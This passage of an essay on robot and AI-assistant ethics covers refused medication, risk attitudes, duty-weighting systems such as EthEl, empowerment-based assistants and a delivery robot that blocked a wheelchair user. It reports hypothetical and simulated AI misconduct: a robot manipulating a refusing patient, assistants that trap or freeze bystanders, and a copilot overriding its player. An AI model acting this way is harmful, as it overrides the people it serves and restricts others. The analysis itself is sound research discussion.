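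The reply protects the patient in the numerical case, but only with those numbers. If the treatment were worth 20 points, the machine would manipulate her. Uncertainty gives some further protection, because a machine that isn't sure what she wants can treat her "no" as evidence. But other evidence can outweigh her refusal, and a sufficiently confident machine would go ahead. Designers who want a refusal to be binding can make it a constraint, so that the robot may explain and ask but may never force or trick her. They would then need a separate rule for a patient whose fever has left her too confused to understand that she is refusing water.

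### Whose attitude to risk?

Even a robot that values every outcome exactly as the patient does can make a choice she would reject. Suppose she feels slightly dizzy one night and the robot must decide whether to wake a nurse. Say a call always means a loss of 2 points, for lost sleep and the nurse's time. If the robot doesn't call, there is a 1 per cent chance of an emergency that nobody notices until morning, which means a loss of 100 points. The expected loss is 2 points for calling and 1 for waiting, so a robot that maximises expected utility waits, but the patient may prefer the small, certain loss.

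She is risk-averse, and the robot is risk-neutral. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) connects this difference to the "moral proxy problem". A machine that bears no moral responsibility of its own acts as a proxy for people, but it is often unclear which people. They could be "low-level" agents, such as the patient or the night carer whom the robot replaces, or "high-level" agents, such as manufacturers and regulators, who decide how thousands of robots behave.

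Caution that seems sensible on a single night looks wasteful to a manufacturer considering 10,000 of them. Calling every time loses 20,000 points, while waiting loses about 10,000, because about 100 of the nights turn into emergencies. Waiting would be worse only if there were more than 200 emergencies, and the chance of that is practically zero if the nights are independent.

Some patients may simply consider an emergency worse than 100 points, but Thoma offers an example designed to exclude this explanation. A rescue centre can save one person for certain, or take a 50 per cent chance of saving three. If every life counts equally, the gamble is better on average, saving 1.5 people. Many people would still choose the certain rescue, and Thoma finds this neither irrational nor immoral. But if the centre faces the same choice 100 times, refusing the gamble seems unreasonable, because always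 gambling saves 150 people on average, compared with 100 for always taking the certain option, and has less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100.

Thoma argues that designers have to choose between the two perspectives, and that both have drawbacks. If the robot acts for the patient, she should perhaps be able to set its attitude to risk, or it should by default adopt the most cautious attitude a reasonable person might have. The total results will then almost certainly be worse. If the robot acts for the manufacturer or the regulator, the total results improve, but a company or a government takes over decisions that individuals used to make. It also becomes harder to assign responsibility, since it seems unfair to blame a patient for a gamble she would never have taken, or a manufacturer for the worse overall results of its customers' caution. Designers who program a robot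 to maximise expected utility in the usual way have chosen the manufacturer's or regulator's perspective, often without noticing.

The low-level side has the better case for the refused tablet, because the patient mainly risks her own health, whereas in the rescue example the risk falls on strangers. The high-level argument also relies on the robots' errors being independent. If every robot of one model misreads the same symptom, a large number of nights no longer guarantees a good total.

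### The Andersons' robot, which weighs three duties

Since the 2000s, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson have worked on cases in which patients refuse medicine. Their first adviser program, Jeremy, applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism by adding up pleasure and suffering, weighted by probability. According to Misselhorn, they came to doubt this method, particularly because they worried about fairness, and turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross held that people have several duties, each binding unless a stronger one conflicts with it. The Andersons took three duties from medical ethics: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harming her and to do her good.

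Each possible action receives a score for every duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for strong fulfilment. In one of Misselhorn's cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds. The patient understands the likely complications, which are not very serious. A nurse can accept the refusal or keep trying to persuade the patient.

| Duty | Accept the refusal | Keep persuading |
|---|---|---|
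| Respect autonomy | +2 | −1 |
| Avoid harm | −1 | +1 |
| Do good | −1 | +1 |

Persuasion scores −1 on autonomy, not −2, because it interferes with her choice less than force would. Adding the scores gives 0 for accepting her refusal and 1 for persuading her, so a robot that weighted the duties equally would keep trying to persuade her. The Andersons did not want to assume equal weights, so they asked ethics experts for verdicts on particular cases and used inductive logic programming, in which a computer searches for a rule that fits the verdicts. The program derived a principle from the verdicts on four of the 18 possible combinations of scores, and this principle also gave the correct verdict on the other 14.

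Two similar-sounding versions of the principle lead to opposite conclusions in the kind of case it is meant for. In Misselhorn's wording, carers should override a refusal if doing so violates autonomy only slightly and the patient would otherwise suffer some harm or miss a great benefit. The nurse should then keep persuading, since the violation is slight and some harm is likely. The Andersons have also expressed the condition as whether the patient's decision is fully autonomous. This patient understands what she is refusing, so on their wording the nurse should accept her decision.

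The Andersons then used the principle in EthEl, a system that reminds older people to take medicine. A doctor or nurse enters the time a dose is due, the greatest harm that missing it could do, how long that harm would take to appear, and the greatest benefit of taking it. The system recalculates the three duties as time passes. It repeats the reminder when doing so becomes preferable to leaving the patient alone, and notifies a relative or a medical service when notifying them becomes preferable. A simpler device might call the doctor after every third refusal, whether the patient had declined a vitamin or a heart drug. The Andersons also ran EthEl's procedure on Nao, a walking, talking robot 58 centimetres tall.

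A later version worked out both the duties and the principle from a dialogue with an expert. Its rule compares two actions and prefers the first if any of these conditions holds:

- It scores at least 1 point better on avoiding harm.
- It scores at least 3 points better on benefit.
- It scores no more than 1 point worse on harm, 3 points worse on benefit and 1 point worse on autonomy.

The following scores are invented. Suppose the patient refuses a vitamin. Notifying the doctor scores 0 on harm, +1 on benefit and −1 on autonomy, while leaving her alone scores 0, −1 and +1. Notifying is 2 points better on benefit, which is not enough, and 2 points worse on autonomy, which is too much. Leaving her alone meets the third condition, so the robot does not contact the doctor. If she refuses a heart drug instead, the harm scores might be +1 for notifying and −1 for leaving her alone. Notifying is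 then 2 points better on harm, which meets the first condition, so the robot contacts the doctor.

Under this rule, the robot never hides a tablet in the patient's soup just to increase the number of doses taken. But in the heart-drug case it would notify the doctor however well the patient understood her decision, because the first condition doesn't take autonomy into account. As Misselhorn states it, the rule can also contradict itself when notifying is exactly 1 point better on harm. Notifying then meets the first condition, while leaving her alone can meet the third, so each action ranks above the other.

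Misselhorn objects that three duties are too few, since physical health and psychological wellbeing can conflict, and dignity, privacy and enjoyment matter as well. She also doubts that anyone has the expertise to settle such questions for other people. Reasonable people weigh the same considerations differently, so she considers a rule that experts write without consulting patients paternalistic. The Andersons have since tried giving some weight to public opinion, but she replies that this only adds the majority's view to the experts'.

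In their contribution to Poulsen, Byford and colleagues' *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the Andersons recommend keeping people involved where the ethics is in dispute. This answers part of the objection, but someone still has to decide which questions are in dispute, and a patient who refuses a drug for religious reasons may disagree with her doctor about that.

### A robot that learns one patient's values

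Misselhorn proposes a robot that would act as a "moral avatar", an extension of its user's moral character. Its designers would start from a fixed list of values, which Misselhorn takes from Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen's capabilities approach. That approach sets out what people need to flourish, such as bodily health and the freedom to form their own idea of a good life. Interviews with older people would show what these values mean to them in daily care. The robot would then present its user with scenarios and ask, for example, how soon it should intervene if she stops moving, or whether it may send her medical readings to a hospital. It would infer from her answers how she ranks the values, and keep adjusting the ranking as she corrected its decisions.

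Misselhorn gives no formula, but the antibiotic case can illustrate what the robot would learn. If autonomy has a weight of *v*, and harm and benefit each have a weight of 1, accepting the refusal scores 2*v* − 2 and persuading the patient scores 2 − *v*. Accepting therefore scores higher when *v* is above about 1.33. Two patients could refuse in the same words, and the robot would give each the response she thinks right. A patient who worries about her health might have a *v* of 1, so the robot would remind her again, but it would drop the subject with a patient who prizes her independence and has a *v* of 2.

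One objection is that people give up some of their moral autonomy when they delegate moral decisions to a machine. Misselhorn answers that the avatar decides only when its user can't, for example when the user is about to forget to take a tablet, and that the user can override it at any time. Other critics think that care is about dependence, and that older people who cling to independence misunderstand what they need. Misselhorn finds this patronising, although she agrees that nobody should have to use such a robot and that it must not leave people isolated.

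The power to override the robot protects a patient who refuses a tablet, but it doesn't settle whether the robot should pour her another glass of wine. If her profile ranks health highly, the robot can remind her of the sleeping pill before it pours, and she can tell it to pour anyway. Learning more about her values would not resolve the conflict, because she really does want to drink less when asked in the morning and want another glass in the evening. She could decide in advance which wish the robot should obey, but that would limit her power to override it.

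Adam Poulsen, in a paper with colleagues, supports a similar but more restricted design. His care robots would adapt to each patient's values only in situations their designers had fixed beforehand, and never in ways that compromised safety. This would prevent some bad surprises, but the designers could define "safety" so broadly that it amounted to the clinic's metric.

Misselhorn proposes the moral avatar only for people who are physically frail but mentally able to make basic decisions about their lives. The proposal therefore offers little guidance on patients with advanced dementia, whose refusals are often the hardest to interpret.

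### Design from care ethics

The Andersons' robot and the moral avatar both treat a refusal as a conflict between values that somebody has to rank. Care ethics begins with the relationship between the two parties and asks whether the care is any good. Pirni and colleagues draw on the political theorist Joan Tronto, who divides care into phases and links a moral quality to each:

- Caring about someone means noticing a need, which takes attentiveness.
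- Taking care of it means accepting responsibility for doing something.
- Giving care means doing the work, which takes competence.
- Receiving care means that the person responds, and the carer has to be responsive to what that response reveals.
- Caring with others, which Tronto added for democratic societies, depends on trust and solidarity.

In the fourth phase of Tronto's account, the patient's refusal is part of the evidence about whether the care suits her, whereas a robot that counts doses would treat it as a failure to comply. An attentive robot might notice that she has refused on three evenings and has started holding on to the furniture when she walks. It would ask her how the tablets make her feel and, if she agreed, pass her answer to a nurse who could change the dose. This could resolve the refusal without anyone overriding her. In the same case, a robot using the Andersons'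 scores could only accept her refusal or keep trying to persuade her.

Aimee van Wynsberghe, a robot ethicist, has turned this approach into a design method by combining care ethics with value-sensitive design, in which engineers consider from the start which values a product will affect. Pirni and colleagues sympathise with her criticism of rigid rules. They warn that a robot that must protect people could take its orders literally and stop them from doing anything, because people who do nothing rarely get hurt.

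Care ethics is less helpful when the carer has learned all the facts and the disagreement remains. Suppose the tablet causes no side effects, the nurse has explained everything, and the patient still doesn't want it. Tronto accepts that care involves conflict and that being attentive and responsive will not be enough to resolve it. In response, Pirni and colleagues add two principles, autonomy and vulnerability, which are meant to guide decisions without dictating them. In this case the two principles conflict, so the designers would still have to decide which takes priority or have the robot refer the question to a person.

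### Care robots in use

Care homes and day centres already use robots, mostly for company and chores. The Straits Times' *‘You don’t feel so alone’* describes machines that cook, deliver meals, play chess and give massages at a centre for older people in Beijing. The centre has deployed 43 robots since it opened, and officials say it has withdrawn about ten for modification after feedback from users. None of the thought experiments includes this way of correcting a badly designed machine, in which users complain and staff remove it. The operator defends the remaining robots by saying that all of them are in use. Use is a measure of engagement, and it is better evidence of benefit for a massage that people book than for a conversation they are trying to leave.

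Global Times' *How large is China's companion robot market?* reports that a nursing home in Shenzhen has used robots since 2019 and now relies on them for daily companionship and psychological counselling. The home's vice president says they can ease loneliness. This is weak evidence of benefit, because the claim is the home's own and the newspaper is state-run. But the article does show that robots are now used for emotional work, where an incentive to prolong conversations would matter most.

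A study in Singapore may provide firmer evidence. The Straits Times' *Robots to mingle with seniors at care centres in Singapore* reports that researchers planned to observe about 70 older people at four centres for six months from February 2026. They wanted to see whether two small robots, Lovot and Kebbi, make quiet people more willing to join in with others. This is a better goal than time spent with the robot, because a robot could hold someone's attention all day without making them more sociable. Some people at the centres have dementia, so they are outside the group for whom Misselhorn designed her avatar. The organisation that runs the centres says the robots will not replace staff in supervision or decision-making.

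In Britain, the University of Nottingham and the charity Age UK Bristol placed robots in the homes of older people who live independently. Two or three times a week for six weeks, volunteers called through the robots, steered the robots around the room and guided the residents through exercises. ICT&health's *Zorgrobots vergroten welzijn en zelfvertrouwen ouderen* reports that residents became more confident about going out and slightly less physically frail. Because a volunteer controlled the robot throughout, they could hear when a resident didn't feel like exercising and ask why.

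## An assistant that helps one person and restricts another

A care robot may be able to give a patient more choices even if it can't tell what she wants. For example, it could move a cabinet away from her door without knowing whether she is going to the kitchen or the garden. But if it leaves the cabinet outside her husband's room, he will have fewer choices. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) simulated assistants designed to increase one user's choices and found that they often left a bystander with less control over his surroundings. The user and the bystander were both computer programs moving around a small grid, so the results do not show how often this would happen in a real home.

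### What a person's actions can change

Empowerment measures how much a person's own actions influence what happens next. For a state *s*, such as a particular arrangement of people and furniture, the formula is

E(*s*) = max I(*A*; *S′*)

*A* is the series of actions the person takes over a fixed number of steps, and *S′* is the resulting state. *I* is the mutual information between them, which measures how much, in bits, knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the result. Empowerment is the largest value of *I* across all ways of choosing actions, so it depends on what the person could do rather than what they are likely to do.

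Suppose the patient and her husband each have a room with four places to stand, and the hall outside has four more. The cabinet blocks her door, so she can choose among four places, and her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Her husband can choose among eight, so his is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Empowerment depends on a person's control over where they end up, so hers would be zero if a faulty wheelchair took her to one of her four places at random, whichever way she steered.

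When the robot drags the cabinet from her door to his, her empowerment rises to 3 bits and his falls to 2. A robot that maximises only her empowerment counts this as a gain of one bit.

Yang and colleagues use a variant called effective empowerment, which *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) defines as the mutual information between a person's actual actions and the future states, without maximising over the ways they could act. Their assistant has no information about how the user behaves, so it estimates effective empowerment by simulation. It tries each move the user could make next, has everyone move at random after that, and measures how much the user's position three steps later reveals about that first move. The estimate therefore covers only the near future, and it counts positions whether or not anyone wants to be in them.

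### Why empowerment looked like a good goal

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed human empowerment as a rough substitute for the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which forbids a robot to injure a person or let one come to harm. Harm is hard to define, even for lawyers, and robots understand it far less well. A robot that maximises human empowerment needs no definition of harm, because a person who is dead, trapped or disabled has less influence over their surroundings. In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way but does not damage the robot. The person has the most empowerment when the robot stands in the beam, so the robot would move there, but only when the person is close enough to the beam to want to pass.

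Salge and Polani do not offer this as a complete ethics for robots. The robot has to recognise people and know what they can perceive and do. It also matters how many steps ahead the robot looks, because some restrictions, such as environmental laws, limit people's freedom now to prevent greater damage later.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, had a more practical reason. Assistants usually infer a person's goal and help with it, which goes wrong when the inference is wrong. In one simulation, a person in the middle of a grid was surrounded by four heavy blocks that an assistant could move. An assistant that chose between two possible goals, one of them correct, succeeded in all 100 trials, and the person needed 2.57 steps on average. When the real goal was missing from its list, the success rate fell to 55 per cent. The assistant sometimes put a block on top of the real goal,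 and the person then waited beside it, giving the assistant no further clue. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment succeeded every time, though the person needed 4.8 steps.

They also tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft on to a landing site. An automated copilot could change the player's commands but couldn't see the site. Its reward was

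R = R_original + *c* × E_human

where R_original rewards successful landings and *c* sets the weight of empowerment. Calculating empowerment was too slow for a live game, so they used the spread of the positions the lander could reach by random moves. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with this one. They also gave it a higher average rating for control, 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. When *c* was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, since a craft in stable flight has more places to go than one that has landed. The player's freedom of movement had become a poor proxy for what the player wanted, which was to land.

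In *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, a conference abstract on the same work, Yang and colleagues suggest that empowerment is especially useful in care, where a carer may want to improve someone's broad autonomy instead of helping with one task. But homes and hospitals contain several people, and earlier tests of empowerment-based assistants mostly included only one. Salge and Polani, discussing a robot and a person, had already noted that control over something shared is limited, so if one agent has all of it, the other has none. The same problem arises between two people who share a corridor.

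### Defining the loss to the bystander

To say that an assistant disempowers a bystander, one needs something to compare it with. Yang and colleagues compare the trained assistant's policy, π_A, with a reference policy, π_ref. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For each one, they add up the bystander's empowerment over time, with later steps counting for less, and average the total over the possible starting positions. If J_B is this average, the bystander's loss is

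D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π_A)

and the assistant disempowers the bystander when D_B is positive. The definition does not mention intentions, and it does not require the bystander to want anything that has become unavailable.

Their theorem relates this loss to the assistant's individual choices. Call an action a trade-off if it gains the user at least δ_U of future empowerment and costs the bystander at least δ_B. Let H(*s*) be the set of trade-offs available in state *s*, and *d*(*s*) the number of times the assistant visits that state, again with later visits counting for less. The quantity that matters is

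η = Σ *d*(*s*) × [π_A(H|*s*) − π_ref(H|*s*)]₊

The bracket is how much more often the trained assistant chooses a trade-off in that state than the reference assistant does, or zero if it chooses one less often. Yang and colleagues predict from the theorem that disempowerment depends on how often an assistant takes such opportunities, not on whether the environment offers them.

In an invented case, an assistant can put a box either in the bystander's doorway or in an empty corner. Putting it in the doorway leaves the bystander with one bit less future empowerment than putting it in the corner. The reference assistant chooses the doorway 20 per cent of the time. The trained assistant chooses it 70 per cent of the time, because doing so saves the user a step. The bystander therefore loses an average of 0.5 bits more per visit to this state with the trained assistant than with the reference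 one. If *d*(*s*) is 4, then η is 2 and the bystander loses 2 bits in total. An assistant that always used the corner would cause no such loss in the same room.

How often a trained assistant will choose the doorway depends on its objective, its abilities and the layout of the room, and the theorem doesn't predict this frequency.

### Four hundred small rooms

Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts of walls, boxes and goals on a grid of five squares by five. The user and the bystander each earned a reward for reaching their own goal, and neither person's reward depended on the other's. Both followed a standard route-planning program. The assistant was more capable in some layouts than in others, with 100 layouts for each of four levels:

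- It has a body and can push a box next to it.
- It has a body and can push or pull a box next to it.
- It has no body and can move any box at any time.
- It has no body, can move any box, and can also freeze the bystander for three steps.

In each layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach a goal, an objective they call goal inference. Their appendix says that the goal-inference assistant knows the goal, so it does not harm the bystander by guessing wrongly. Neither objective gave the bystander any weight. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

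| What the assistant can do | Maximise user's empowerment | Help with user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43 | 49 |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

Each figure has a standard error of five percentage points or less. The results for the two objectives do not differ significantly in the first two rows, but they clearly do in the last two. Since the layouts were the same for both, the difference must come from what the assistants learned to do.

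An earlier version of the study used four hand-built grids instead of random ones. The bystander was worse off in these grids whether the assistant maximised empowerment, Du and colleagues' measure of spread, or either of two measures of how many states the user could reach. The task did not force a conflict, because both people could stand on the goal square at the same time. In one grid, the assistant left a box in the hallway that the bystander needed to use.

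The rates are little guide to how often this would happen in an ordinary room. The program that generated the layouts started the user in a tight spot with boxes alongside and placed the other boxes away from the bystander's route. The user therefore needed boxes moved, while the bystander usually had a clear route that a moved box could block. This is a sensible way to look for the problem, but it probably makes it more common than it would be with furniture placed at random.

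### How the assistants did it

Yang and colleagues examined the layouts with the most disempowerment at each level of capability, so the behaviour they saw may not be typical. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some towards the bystander's goal and couldn't pull them back. It then stood on the goal for the rest of the run while the bystander repeatedly tried to reach it. This happened when the assistant maximised empowerment, but not when it was helping with the user's goal.

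An assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them to leave a narrow gap and stood in it, much as a delivery robot might block a pavement. It had no information about where the bystander was going, and it moved only when the user came that way. Results varied considerably between training runs on this layout, so the behaviour depended partly on chance.

When the assistant had no body, the bystander started shut in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the bystander there. An assistant that helped with the user's goal had no reason to open the corner, because the goal never appeared there. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment had a slight reason to open it, because doing so gave the user one more place to go. The bystander's loss was less severe with this second assistant.

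The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. This happened mainly when the assistant was helping with the user's goal, and it accounts for the 96 per cent figure. Yang and colleagues suggest that such an assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that gets in the user's way. They argue that the assistant that maximised empowerment had less reason to freeze anyone because its simulations already assumed a randomly moving bystander.

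If that is right, the 27 per cent figure may result more from how empowerment was calculated than from the idea of empowerment itself. Salge and Polani observed that an unpredictable agent nearby reduces another agent's empowerment, because it makes the results of that agent's actions less predictable. A frozen bystander is perfectly predictable, so an assistant that looked further ahead, or predicted the effects of freezing more accurately, might find that freezing the husband increases the wife's empowerment.

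### Why more ability did not always mean more harm

When the assistant was maximising empowerment, the rate of harm to the bystander fell from 56 to 31 per cent once it lost its body and could move any box, even though it could then do more. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the assistant having more ways to free the user, fewer of which happened to hurt the bystander. Without a body, it can put a box in the far corner instead of having to leave it near where it found it. It also can't stand in anyone's way, which was how the other assistants did much of their harm in the layouts examined.

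An assistant helping with the user's goal showed no such improvement. Its rate went from 61 to 58 per cent, which is well within chance. The fall from 31 to 27 per cent when the assistant that maximised empowerment gained the power to freeze is also too small to mean much. The 96 per cent figure does matter, because it shows that the same extra ability can be nearly harmless with one objective and disastrous with another.

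### An assistant that acts at random

All these rates depend on a comparison with a random assistant, which Yang and colleagues use to represent having no assistant. The two differ, because a random assistant sometimes lets a trapped bystander out by accident and sometimes freezes a free one. The comparison can therefore mislead in both directions, as the invented figures below show.

| Bystander's empowerment, in bits | No assistant | Random assistant | Trained assistant |
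|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander starts behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves it there | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Assistant can freeze people, and the trained one does so occasionally | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Under the random comparison, the assistant in the first row counts as disempowering the bystander, even though he is exactly as free as he would have been without it. The assistant in the second row does not count as disempowering him, even though he would have been better off if nobody had installed it.

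The bystander in the corner is an example of the first problem. Leaving him there could still be called a failure, since under the definition of blame that Kleiman-Weiner developed with Halpern, an agent can be to blame for standing by when it could have helped. But failing to rescue someone is different from restricting him, and a single percentage that combines the two is hard to interpret.

The random assistant's abilities also differ between rows of the results. Where the trained assistant can freeze people, the random one can too, which lowers the standard the trained one has to meet. This could account for part of the fall from 56 to 27 per cent. Comparing each assistant with an empty square, or with an assistant that stays switched off, would help to show whether it does. The difference between 27 and 96 per cent is more reliable, because both assistants in that row were compared with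 the same baseline.

### Counting both people's empowerment

The most obvious fix is to include the bystander in the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues tested a joint objective on 110 layouts, with the assistant maximising J_U + J_B, the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of those layouts, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The researchers report that the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and did not change it significantly in the rest. It also increased the bystander's reward but reduced the user's.

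The paper's appendix describes the 110 layouts as ones in which people had to pick up a key before entering the goal, with the positions of key and goal varied systematically. They were not a sample of the 400 random layouts. The earlier version of the paper presents its hand-built grid with the blocked hallway as one of the 110. This design explains why 96 per cent of the 110 showed disempowerment, compared with 56 per cent of the random layouts in which the assistant could push and pull. The joint objective was therefore tested on layouts where harm was almost guaranteed, and its performance in rooms with less conflict is unknown.

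The size of the benefit is also unclear. In the earlier version, which covers the same number of layouts, the bystander's empowerment rose in 51 layouts and didn't in 55. That is 48 per cent, so the later version's 52 per cent may come from swapping the two groups. Where the bystander's empowerment rose, it ended on average only 2.08 per cent above the level with a random assistant. In the other layouts it ended 0.59 per cent below, which was not a significant difference. The joint objective mostly stopped the assistant from making things worse for the bystander, but did little to help.

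Adding the two totals does not rule out harm either. In the example of the couple, moving the cabinet from her door to his raises her empowerment from 2 bits to 3 and lowers his from 3 to 2. The sum is 5 bits both times, so the robot is indifferent. If her door opened on to a larger hall and clearing it gave her 4 bits, the robot would shut him in. It would instead put the cabinet somewhere that blocks neither of them if such a place existed and it could get the cabinet there.

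Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant which gives up some of its user's reward to protect other people could be better aligned with society's values, and say that there is no ground truth about whom to put first. They also point out that the approach is limited in practice because the assistant has to know what every bystander can do. If an assistant in a hospital corridor gave equal weight to its user and ten visitors, the user would have one eleventh of the total weight.

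### Penalties for side effects

Engineers had already tried to protect things that an objective leaves out by penalising an agent for changing the world too much. Such penalties don't require the agent to know who else is present. Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues' *Penalizing Side Effects using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2019), penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. If *s* is the current state and *b* a baseline state, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing, the penalty is

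(1/*N*) × Σ max(0, R(*b*, *x*) − R(*s*, *x*))

The sum covers all *N* possible states *x*. R(*b*, *x*) is 1 if the agent is already in state *x*, falls with every step it would need to get there, and is 0 if it can't get there.

In a simple world with two states, the husband's door is either clear or blocked. The baseline is a clear door, and moving the cabinet takes one step, so R is 0.9. If the robot blocks the door but can pull the cabinet away again, the reachability of a clear door falls from 1 to 0.9, and the penalty is 0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.05. If it can only push, the cabinet is stuck, the reachability falls to 0, and the penalty is 0.5. The husband can't get out in either case, but the penalty is ten times smaller when the robot could pull the cabinet away, even if it never does.

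Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises it for changing its ability to achieve them. Apart from a scaling factor, the reward is

R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |Q_i(*s*, *a*) − Q_i(*s*, ∅)|

Q_i(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could expect for extra goal *i* after taking action *a*, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the only extra goal is to reach a charging point in the hall. Blocking the husband's door does not affect this goal, so it incurs no penalty. Clearing the wife's door might open a shorter route to the charger and raise Q from 3 to 5, which incurs a penalty of 2λ. The vertical bars make an improvement count as much as a loss, so the robot is penalised for helping her but not for shutting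 him in. Other extra goals would protect him only if they happened to depend on his door.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) points out that both penalties measure what the agent itself could still do. It groups them with *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), which Yang and colleagues describe as having an agent consider the reward that a future agent could achieve in the same environment. That comes closer to taking other people into account. However, if the robot freezes the husband for three steps and he then thaws, the next agent finds the room just as it was, so considering future tasks would do little for him while he is frozen.

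None of these penalties gives the robot a reason to free someone who was trapped before it arrived, because they are designed to stop an agent from interfering. But an assistant has to interfere to help somebody, and a penalty strong enough to keep it away from the husband's door might also keep it away from the wife's.

### Considerate reinforcement learning

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues reward an agent directly for how well other people can do after it has finished. The agent doesn't need to know exactly who they are. It has a set of value functions V, each giving the total reward that somebody could expect from a given state, and a probability P(V) for each. On reaching a final state *s′*, it receives

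α₁ × *r*₁ + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(*s′*)

Here *r*₁ is the agent's own reward and γ is the discount factor. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to everyone else's. At every earlier step the agent receives only α₁ × *r*₁. If α₂ is 0, the objective is the original one, and if α₁ is 0, the agent works only for others.

They also give more cautious alternatives to the average. One uses the lowest V(*s′*) in the set, so the agent focuses on whoever would be worst off. Another replaces each V(*s′*) with the smaller of V(*s′*) and V(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state. The agent then loses reward for leaving someone worse off than at the start but gains nothing for leaving them better off.

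These versions can lead the robot to different actions in the same situation. In the invented example below, the two value functions are the wife's and the husband's, and they are equally probable. The two coefficients and the discount factor are all 1, and moving the cabinet to the far end of the hall takes the robot 2 points of effort. The last three columns give the robot's total reward after subtracting the effort.

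| What the robot does | Wife's value | Husband's value | Average | Worst off | Capped at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the cabinet | 4 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Puts it at his door | 12 | 5 | 8.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Takes it down the hall | 9 | 10 | 7.5 | 7 | 5 |

A robot that uses the average puts the cabinet at the husband's door, because the wife gains more than he loses. A robot that prioritises the worst-off person takes it down the hall. The capped version leaves the cabinet where it is, because it gets no credit for helping the wife and moving the cabinet takes effort. It would help her only if its own reward, *r*₁, gave it a reason to. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add that even the capped version may allow an agent to do harm and then do just enough good to make up for it.

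Under the basic formula, the agent counts other people's prospects only when it finishes, so it can avoid the penalty for bad prospects by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot be the best policy if every step reduces the agent's total reward, there is no discounting and some policy is sure to finish. Under those conditions, the losses from delay eventually exceed any penalty.

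The formula also assumes that other people act after the agent, which is no help to a husband who wants to leave his room now. For people who act at the same time, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use rewards instead of value functions:

α₁ × *r*₁ + Σ α_i × (expected reward of person *i* at this step)

One example is an agent that takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it for a whole shift, long after the agent has finished using it. Suppose the agent loses 3 points by returning an axe, and a colleague loses 10 if the agent keeps it. If α₁, the weight on the agent's own points, is 1, the agent returns the axe when the colleague's coefficient is above 0.3. This formula would also count the loss to a frozen bystander at every step.

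To use it, the agent has to know a good deal about other people, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. If the agent believes there is only a 20 per cent chance that the colleague needs the axe, the colleague's expected loss from not having it falls to 2 points. The agent then returns the axe only if the coefficient is above 1.5, which would mean caring more about the colleague's reward than about its own. An assistant can similarly misjudge a stranger in a corridor, because it has had no chance to learn where he is going. Measuring his empowerment would at least show that he can no longer get past.

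## Delivery robots on pavements and in hospital corridors

Delivery robots already share pavements and hospital corridors with people who have ordered nothing from them. Researchers who simulate an assistant, as Yang and colleagues did, can inspect its objective and rerun the same scenario. But after an incident in the street, outsiders usually have a video, a witness and a statement from the company. They can't determine the robot's objective from these, so it is often hard to tell whether the fault lay in the objective, in the robot's perception or in how the company deployed it.

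### A robot on a kerb ramp

On 21 October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue. A food delivery robot, one of a fleet that Starship Technologies was testing there, stood ahead of her on the kerb ramp up to the pavement. In her account on the National Center on Disability and Journalism's site, the robot had not crossed with the other pedestrians and did not move as the walk signal ended. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the road, and she squeezed up on to the pavement. In a tweet that day, reproduced by Food On Demand, she said the robot would stay on the ramp until it sensed that it was safe to cross.

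The university paused the tests less than two hours after she posted, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). Hers was the second complaint that month. The Spoon reports that Alisa Grishman, who also uses a wheelchair, had said a Starship robot blocked her on a pavement.

Starship and the university withdrew the robots, and Starship then changed their software. Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*, which relies on a Fast Company report, says the tests resumed and the service opened in January. It describes the ramp as "partially" blocked, a milder account than Ackerman's. Starship has since responded to complaints in Britain by saying that its robots are perfectly safe and that perceptions need to change.

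### How a planner scores a path

The part of a robot's software that chooses its route is called a planner. It typically generates many possible paths, including stopping, gives each one a cost and takes the cheapest, and it does this again several times a second as people move. A cost is a utility with the sign reversed. One common form, with an extra term at the end, is

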